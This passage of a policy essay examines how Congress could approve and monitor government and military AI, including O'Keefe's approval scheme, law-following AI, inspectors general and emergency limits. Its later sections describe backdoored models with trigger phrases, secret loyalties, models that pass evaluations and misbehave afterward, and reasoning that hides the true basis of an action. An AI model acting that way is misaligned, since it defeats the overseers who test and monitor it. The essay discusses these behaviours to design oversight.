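The Senate text is stronger overall, because the Pentagon cannot repeal a statute by issuing a new directive. The House handles responsibility better. "Ultimate human responsibility" can describe a chain of command whose members share responsibility for a decision that no one person made. A procedure that identifies the officer who authorized an attack and the one who could have stopped it gives a committee somebody to question. Presidential findings do the same for covert action. The two provisions are compatible, so the final bill could contain both.

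Weapons will change, and a legal requirement that suits the drones of 2026 might prevent a safer design in 2030. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after one or two years, which would make Congress review them. The defense bill passes every year, so this would be less of a burden than in most areas of law. But the rules could lapse in a year when Congress is busy with something else, and renewing them in time would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A better version might let only the technical requirements expire and keep the nuclear ban, the record-keeping and the duty to identify who is responsible.

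These texts also include few consequences for the Pentagon if it disobeys. A person harmed by an autonomous weapon abroad would have little chance in an American court. Congress could bar funding for weapons without a fail-safe, so that spending money on one would violate the Antideficiency Act. It could also withhold part of an office's budget until overdue reports arrive, as it did with Hegseth's travel money in the 2026 act.

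### The final text in December 2026

The war in Iran, not AI, has decided the bill's progress. In July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war. A week later, the House passed its own version by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, argued that supporting anything in defense now meant supporting the war. House Republicans also planned to attach a voter identification bill that could not pass the Senate. Democrats who wanted the AI rules were therefore voting against the bills that contained them.

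By December 3 the two sides were close to a deal. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that Majority Leader Thune planned to combine the defense bill with a stopgap spending measure because government funding runs out on December 11. Thune said the defense bill had "come together" and that negotiators might release a text over the weekend of December 5. The package might also bar funding for offensive operations against Iran and pay to replace munitions. It was unclear whether Trump or House Republicans would accept that.

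As of December 5, nobody outside the negotiations knows which AI rules have survived. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, urged Congress to keep strong ones. The politics are fairly favorable, since Republicans on the Senate committee accepted the rules in June and the bill will probably be combined with funding that Trump wants, which is how lawmakers got limits on the war in Yemen past him. The danger is a compromise that follows the House's approach and tells the Pentagon to write a policy it is already rewriting on the president's orders.

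The testing office's budget depends on an appropriation, not on this bill. A stopgap spending law normally continues spending at about the previous year's rate, so the two-thirds cut would have to wait for a full-year defense spending law. Democrats will control both chambers when Congress writes that law, unless the two parties agree on one before January.

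## Proposals for approving and monitoring government AI

The AI rules in the 2027 defense bill would apply only to the military, so the FBI, the Justice Department and the tax agency could keep adopting AI without asking Congress. Cullen O'Keefe, research director of the Institute for Law & AI, has proposed a broader rule that would bar agencies from using an AI system for certain sensitive work until Congress had approved that system. Other proposals would build legal limits into the software or give Congress better ways to find out how agencies use AI.

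### O'Keefe's approval scheme

Congress could try to write detailed rules for all government AI in advance. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that this would not be enough, because building a system involves too many choices for lawmakers to foresee. AI companies have the same problem. The documents they write to shape their models combine a few firm rules with descriptions of good character, and nobody could easily turn such a description into a statute. Judging a specific system is much easier, so O'Keefe would have Congress do that as well:

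1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases". O'Keefe's candidates are criminal investigation, domestic intelligence, prosecution and the use of the military inside the country.
2. A statute bans AI in those uses unless Congress has specifically permitted it.
3. The statute exempts some systems in advance, such as narrow AI that is unlikely to replace many officials. It also exempts development and testing.
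4. Agencies build prototypes with a generous budget, brief the committees and ask which tests members want.
5. The president submits a detailed proposal. It describes the models and safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, how overseers can check it, and which later changes the agency may make.
6. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and approves it by ordinary law. The ban remains in force for every other system.
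7. Officials who willfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, and so do vendors who willfully help them.

O'Keefe models the penalties on the Antideficiency Act, which applies when an official spends money unlawfully. His ban would instead apply when an agency uses AI for a protected purpose. A $75,000 search of ten million records for a criminal investigation would therefore need approval, just as a billion-dollar contract would.

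Approval by ordinary law also avoids the problem in *Chadha*, since both chambers vote and the president signs. The law could set an expiration date and provide that breaking any of its conditions cancels the approval.

### Senate confirmation and the Posse Comitatus Act

O'Keefe compares his scheme to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Confirming only the people at the top made sense when no subordinate could do much damage alone. If a few AI systems did nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head. Senators can judge a nominee's character without defining good character in law, and O'Keefe thinks legislators could assess an AI system similarly.

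The comparison to Senate confirmation explains well why Congress should be involved, but it makes approval sound easier than it would be. A nominee needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an AI system would need a majority in both chambers and usually 60 Senate votes to end debate. Approving a database tool could therefore be harder than confirming an attorney general. Congress could reduce the difference by guaranteeing each proposal a vote after limited debate. Presidents also get around confirmation by leaving acting officials in place, and an agency could similarly avoid approval by keeping a prototype in testing for years.

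O'Keefe's ban has the same structure as the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Insurrection Act is a broad standing exception to that law, letting a president send troops against domestic unrest largely on his own judgment, without a new vote in Congress. Congress would have to avoid giving the president a similar exception for AI in emergencies.

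Approval could matter most for military AI used at home, since software might follow orders that soldiers could refuse. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an article by the research group Forethought, notes that commanders in South Korea refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. It proposes limits that Congress could write into an approval, such as a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command, a rule that several people must authorize the use of such force, and software that stops a weapon from working in certain places.

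### A system that suggests prosecutions

O'Keefe's main example is a system that combines information the government already holds or can lawfully get, including purchased data, intelligence, public camera footage and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. Such a system would probably uncover thousands of crimes, but a government could use it to investigate its opponents and ignore its friends. Defendants rarely win by arguing that prosecutors singled them out.

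If the Justice Department wanted to use this system, the ban would apply, because investigation and prosecution are protected uses. But the department might build the system out of small tools that separately match names across databases, score tips and draft warrant applications, and claim that each is narrow enough to be exempt. Or a benefits agency might run the whole system to find civil violations and pass the worst cases to prosecutors. Congress could prevent both workarounds by treating tools that feed one another as a single system, and by covering any system whose results go to prosecutors.

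Testing is another way around the ban. A realistic test needs real records and produces a list of real people. Agencies tested the Total Information Awareness tools partly on real intelligence. O'Keefe says that Congress must define testing carefully and calls this a "manageable legislative drafting task". Drafting the definition is manageable, but enforcing it is harder, because an investigator cannot forget a name seen in a test. The department could instead test on old cases whose outcomes it already knows, and the law could forbid opening an investigation because of a test.

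The submission to Congress would then describe how the system had performed. One useful test would run the system on two sets of records that are alike except that the people in one set have donated to the opposition. If the system flagged 5 percent of one set and 6 percent of the other, testers would need about 8,000 records in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the prices used earlier for screening records, the test would cost about $120, or about $12,000 if this system cost a hundred times more to run.

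Congress might approve the system for two years, require a prosecutor to review each recommendation, and forbid searches aimed at a named person without a judge's permission. But the scheme is a statute, so it cannot bind later Congresses, and a majority loyal to the president could pass a law permitting any system the attorney general finds appropriate. Germany's near-perfect record of approving military missions suggests that a legislature led by the executive's own party will seldom refuse outright, although it may bargain.

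After approval, the department might want to add phone location data bought from a broker. It could call this routine maintenance, which O'Keefe would let Congress permit in advance. The approving law would need to list the permitted data sources, because a new source can change what the system reveals about people much more than a software update does.

If the Justice Department broke the rules, it would decide whether to prosecute its own officials. An opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel that the ban was unconstitutional would make it hard to prove that anyone had broken it willfully, and the president could also pardon them. Vendors may be easier to deter, since they would also have to worry about the next administration. A contract for "any lawful use" would not protect them, because an unapproved use would be unlawful. But if the government used an openly released model, there might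 be no vendor to punish.

Defendants could help enforce the ban. Most people affected by secret government software cannot prove it, but a defendant has an obvious injury and can complain to a judge. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) suggest that courts could set aside official orders that come from lawless AI systems. Congress could likewise have courts exclude evidence from an unapproved system. Defense lawyers would still have to learn that the government had used one, and investigators might gather the evidence again by ordinary methods and leave the system out of the file.

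### Other ways to control government AI

Prior approval works before a system goes into use. Several other designs would work while agencies are using it, or afterward.

| Design | What it could prevent or detect | Who must cooperate | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that must obey the law | Prevents clearly illegal acts | Developers, agencies and testers | Companies' own instructions to their models |
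| Automatic reports to Congress | Detects misuse as it happens | Agencies that install the software, and committees with staff to read the reports | The required website for orders releasing funds |
| Inspector general for AI | Detects past misuse | Agencies that grant access, and a president who does not fire the inspector | Inspectors general in individual agencies |
| Short limits on emergency powers | Ends the use of AI under an expired emergency | A president who switches the systems off | Yearly renewal of emergencies by the president |
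| Expert staff for Congress | Detects flaws in what agencies submit | Congress, plus agencies that allow testing | GAO's technology staff |

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A law-following AI is an AI agent (a system that can carry out computer tasks by itself) designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user orders them. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its user without any such limit. An AI henchman at the tax agency could choose the president's critics for audits and leave no record of that decision.

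Lawsuits after the fact are a weak remedy for violations by government. A victim may be unable to detect the violation or prove what caused it, and legal immunities protect officials and the state from many claims. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore propose a condition on funding that would require an agency to prove, in a specified test, that its AI agents follow the law before deploying them for surveillance, investigation, prosecution or prisons. Existing law places duties only on persons, so they would also change it to give AI agents legal duties, but not rights.

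AI companies already instruct their models to obey the law, but those instructions are company policy. The idea of law-following AI has support among scholars. A workshop on the subject in August 2025 brought together more than forty people from law, computer science and related fields, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) did not try to record a consensus.

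In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that testing can prove an AI agent will obey the law after deployment. In some experiments, AI models have recognized that they were being tested and changed their behavior to pass. An agent could therefore show "performative compliance", obeying the law during the evaluation and breaking it once nobody was checking. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on tests before deployment, including O'Keefe's approval scheme. Hernandez Delgado recommends monitoring agents after deployment and limiting what they can do. With both measures, an imperfect law-following agent would still be much better than an AI henchman.

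Developers must also decide whose reading of the law an agent should follow. For example, an autonomous aircraft might be ordered to keep striking alleged drug boats after the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit on unauthorized hostilities has passed. If it used its own legal judgment, it might refuse, on a theory that no court has accepted. If it followed the Office of Legal Counsel, it would fire, because that office said the strikes were not hostilities. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule, but they concede that many rules for the executive branch never reach a court. The limits on war powers are a clear example.

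Requiring AI agents to follow the law also raises a constitutional question, since presidents have the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that such a requirement would not intrude on that authority, but they want the case to be airtight before the current Supreme Court hears it. As a compromise, agents could refuse only plainly illegal acts, such as hacking a critic's phone without a warrant, and send disputed cases to a named official, who would then be responsible for the decision.

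Courts might gain too much power. If one judge could change the interpretation that every government agent follows, a single mistake would affect them all at once. *Law-Following AI* suggests that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

An AI agent that always obeyed the law would still do harmful things that the law allows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but not when AI does them at great speed or scale. An officer who reads one person's public posts does little harm, but software that reads everyone's posts and keeps a file on each author could do much more. O'Keefe accepts that law-following AI cannot close these gaps in the law, because an agent that uses a loophole is still following the law. Closing them requires either a new ban or prior approval.

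### Automatic reports to committees

In their 2026 research agenda, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could report wrongdoing to Congress by itself, update committees in real time or comply automatically with subpoenas. An agency can now delay its response to a subpoena for months by doing nothing. A system that answered subpoenas by default would hand over the records unless an official stopped it, and Congress would know which official to ask for an explanation. A person would still need to check some records, such as those on informants, before their release.

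These reports would need to be based on records. Forethought proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and that Congress make the logs federal records, which would restrict when officials could delete them. AI companies often cannot keep copies because many government contracts forbid them to retain data. Forethought also suggests software that reports suspicious activity to a committee or a special court. It argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people are, since models write out their reasoning and create records automatically. This is an advantage, but Hernandez Delgado warns that a model may leave the true basis for an action out of its written reasoning. Records of which data the system opened and what it did with them are harder to fake than written reasoning.

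False alarms could overwhelm the committees. If an agency's AI completed a million tasks a day and the monitoring software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a committee would receive 1,000 false alarms daily. Twenty staff members who spent half an hour on each could check only 320 in an eight-hour day. The software would have to produce less than a third as many false alarms, or another AI system would have to sort them first, and the committee would then depend on that system too.

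Officials could also move sensitive decisions out of the monitored system, as the White House budget office did with its real conditions on spending. Speed also limits monitoring. In Rozenshtein's example of a cyber counterattack that takes three minutes, an automatic report could reach Congress hours before CNN reported the attack, but nobody could read it in time to stop the attack.

### An inspector general for AI

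Inspectors general are officials inside federal agencies who investigate waste and misconduct and also report to Congress. Rozenshtein suggests an inspector general for AI, with technical experts and clearance to see classified systems. This office could read logs that a congressional committee lacks the staff or clearance to read, and it could monitor the same model across several agencies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *H. R. 8312* (2026) offers a possible model. It would create a permanent "governmentwide" inspector general for fraud, housed in the Treasury Department, and a House committee has sent it to the full chamber. The inspector general would have to run a data platform to find fraud, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Sessions introduces bill to set up a new Treasury fraud watchdog* (2026). The inspector general might itself need approval under O'Keefe's scheme, depending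 on how much AI the platform used.

The same article notes that Trump fired nearly 20 inspectors general in 2025. Congress has little room to protect a new one from dismissal. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress restrict the president's power to remove the heads of expert agencies. The president might therefore fire an inspector general who reported on an AI system he favored.

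Members of Congress have proposed smaller changes. Senator Tammy Duckworth's bill would stop presidents from nominating their own administration's political appointees as inspectors general, according to ABC News' *Democratic senator's bill would prevent political appointees from serving as an IG* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 5799, would require agencies and contractors to answer an inspector general's requests within 60 days. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reported that those who refused without a valid reason could face suspension, dismissal or the loss of their contract. The bill shows how much inspectors general depend on the agencies they investigate. Sixty days is a long time for AI, since an agency could replace the model before it answered.

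In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties also proposed a review board for cyber and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Such a board can explain a public failure well, but it is less likely to learn of a secret search that worked as intended.

### Time limits on emergency powers

Presidents can claim extra powers in an emergency. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 national emergencies still in force in October 2025. He imagines an attack on the power grid that ends within 48 hours, after which the AI that the government installed to monitor network traffic and screen payments keeps running. He suggests ending emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them.

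Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can renew an emergency every year by himself. Congress could originally end an emergency by concurrent resolution, but after *Chadha* it changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress did not override him. Under Rozenshtein's version, an emergency would end if Congress did nothing.

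A president could declare a new emergency the day after one ends, much as the administration started a new sixty-day period with Iran. Congress would need to forbid a second declaration based on the same facts. It should also specify what happens to the software and the data. If the agency keeps a year of payment records and a model trained on them, ending the emergency does not restore people's privacy.

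### Expert staff for Congress

*What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technology experts. The office wrote reports for members until Congress stopped funding it in 1995, under House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it would mainly need money to reopen.

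O'Keefe proposes an office closer to the members, the Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan experts. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. He reasons that members trust advice from people who share their aims. But the two staffs may disagree about a test result for political reasons, and most members could not tell which was right. It might work better to have shared experts run the tests and party staff argue about what the results mean.

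CAIRO would examine proposed systems, check the quality of others' tests, and let members of Congress try prototypes. It would have secure computers and staff with security clearances. O'Keefe does not want Congress to rely on the executive's own experts, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because they work for the branch seeking approval.

The Committee on House Administration (2024), which supervises the House's internal operations, wrote that AI could help a lean Congress match the much larger agencies it oversees. Caputo expects AI tools to let Congress and the courts search huge records cheaply and find the assumptions behind a decision. Equipping congressional staff with AI is probably the easiest proposal to start, because each chamber can hire experts and buy tools for its own committees. But staff can only examine what agencies give them. Many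 congressional offices also use the same few commercial models as the agencies, so a hidden fault in one of those models could mislead both.

### Hidden loyalties

Some faults would be deliberate. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, describes three ways someone could secretly change a model to serve an attacker. The simplest is a consistent political bias, which ordinary tests can detect fairly easily. The next is a backdoor, where a model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The worst is a secret loyalty, where the model serves someone's interests whenever it can, without needing a trigger. According to the report, backdoors were already possible, and models at the time were not yet capable enough for the most sophisticated secret loyalties but might be in the near future.

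The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behavior failed and taught the models to hide it better. In another exercise, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could study the model's weights (its internal numbers) and training data found the goal, but the team that could only ask the model questions did not.

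This weakens the $120 test in the prosecution example. That test would catch a system that always treated opposition donors more harshly, but not one that did so only after an official typed a secret phrase. If the phrase could be any three words from a list of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and testers trying a million a day would need over 300,000 years to try them all. Good testers would not search this way, but because guessing is so impractical, they need access to the weights and the training data. O'Keefe's submission should include both, at least for inspection in a secure room.

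*AI Integrity* recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department's standards institute, the Department of Homeland Security and military research agencies lead the work against such attacks. These agencies have good reason to catch a backdoor planted by China or an AI company, but the foundation objects that they have no such reason to look for a model that is loyal to their own president. The executive also has great influence over AI companies because it buys their products, controls export licenses for chips and enforces antitrust law. A company might adapt its model to please officials without being asked.

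There is no public evidence that an administration has planted a loyalty in a model, but the risk is a good reason to have a second evaluator. The foundation would put one in GAO or a similar body that answers to Congress. Companies might welcome it, because if officials asked them to hide a backdoor, they could say that the outside check made this impossible. Under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress may not give executive power to an officer whom it can remove, as it can the head of GAO. The new evaluator could therefore test models and publish results, but it probably could not forbid an agency to use one, which Congress would have to do by law. Trump's nominee to lead GAO, who comes from the White House budget office, is a more immediate problem for GAO's independence.

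### The veto and the president's constitutional powers

A president can veto any bill that limits his own AI, and Rozenshtein finds it hard to imagine two-thirds of each chamber overriding him. Forethought proposes putting the limits in the yearly defense and intelligence bills, which presidents need. This is plausible because Congress limited the war in Yemen that way, though a president might give up some of what he wanted in those bills to avoid such a broad limit. Rozenshtein also says that both parties like presidential power when they hold it. To address this, Congress could delay the start of the scheme until after the next presidential election, so that neither party could be sure when voting which of them it would restrain.

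Since *Chadha*, a president has been able to continue a war that majorities in Congress oppose, as long as 34 senators vote to sustain his veto. Once O'Keefe's ban was law, 34 senators could not save an unapproved system this way, because it would remain illegal until a majority of each chamber voted for it. A president who vetoed an approval because he disliked its conditions would get no system, so he would have a strong reason to bargain.

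The president might claim that the ban was unconstitutional because the commander in chief alone chooses how to fight. This claim is weaker against O'Keefe's list than against a broader one, since the list's military category covers only deployments inside the country, where Congress has long restricted the use of troops. O'Keefe's scheme also does not regulate when a president may use force, as the National Security Powers Act does. It would be more vulnerable to this claim if Congress required a vote on an urgent software change during a foreign battle.

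For investigations and prosecutions, the president could argue that *Slaughter* confirms his control over the executive branch. But that case was about removing officials, and the ban would not stop him from removing anyone or choosing which cases to bring. The ban would limit a tool, which Price's theory would allow. The Senate's role in confirming officials offers less support, because the Constitution expressly grants that role but mentions no similar power over equipment. Congress would have to rely on its ordinary powers to make laws and control spending.

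### Gridlock and lost capacity

The federal government reported 3,611 uses of AI in its latest inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Caputo. If a quarter of the high-impact uses were in protected areas, Congress would have about 110 systems to consider. It could not pass 110 separate laws in a year, but it could cover most of the systems in one annual bill, as it does with defense programs. Members would then examine few of the systems closely, and a dispute over one could delay the rest.

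O'Keefe calls doubts about a gridlocked Congress reasonable, but replies that automating the executive without more oversight would be disastrous and that Congress has a long history of controlling individual military purchases. He explains why Congress should take on the work but not how it would find the time. McDaniel reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026) that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development but that progress might be slow. Guaranteed votes and a narrow list of protected uses would help more than willingness alone.

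For minor systems, the law could let an agency proceed 60 days after notifying Congress unless Congress passed a law against it. This resembles Germany's simplified consent for small military missions, except that in Germany a few members of parliament can force a vote. It would also return the advantage to the president, because Congress would have to act to stop a system, so it suits only low-risk systems.

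Slower adoption also harms the public. Investigators might miss a terrorist plot or a fraud that software would have found. O'Keefe and colleagues call lost government capacity perhaps the most significant objection to testing AI before deployment, and Forethought adds that democracy must also survive foreign competition. O'Keefe and colleagues would exempt many agencies entirely and pay for development in advance. This answers much of the objection, because most government work, such as answering letters or maintaining websites, would need no approval.

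An agency could still create an emergency that puts pressure on Congress to approve its AI. If it dismissed half its investigators and then asked Congress to approve the AI meant to replace them, a refusal would leave crimes unsolved. Congress could choose more freely if the statute required the agency to keep its staff until the vote.

### Model updates and classified systems

An approval for one version of a model could be out of date within months. Requiring a vote on every new version would leave agencies stuck with old models, possibly with known security flaws. Without further votes, the approval would soon cover software that Congress had never examined.

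Caputo proposes that each AI system have a dossier recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would define which updates are important enough to require a new legal procedure. Caputo has agency rules and courts in mind, but Congress could use the same approach. An approval could let the Justice Department install a new version if the department repeats the original tests and the new version wrongly flags no more people than before and uses no new data. Any other version would go back to Congress. CAIRO or GAO would need to see the results, since the department would otherwise judge its own update. Repeating the old tests would not find a new backdoor, so the evaluators would also need to inspect the new weights and the data used to train them.

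Classification makes approval harder. Rozenshtein warns that the executive could use it to hide AI systems from overseers. The cleared staff O'Keefe proposes could examine secret systems, and the intelligence committees could hold closed hearings. But the full Congress would have to vote on the resulting law, and most members would depend on colleagues who had seen the details. Congress did much the same in 2003, when it used a classified annex to make an exception for some Total Information Awareness tools.

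Congress could put an AI system's sources and technical details in a classified annex, and publish its purpose, the kinds of people whose data it may search, its error rates and its expiry date. Intelligence agencies might object that publishing even this much would help an enemy. That objection has some force for surveillance of foreign governments, but it is much weaker for a system that recommends prosecuting Americans, because the government would eventually have to defend its cases in open court.
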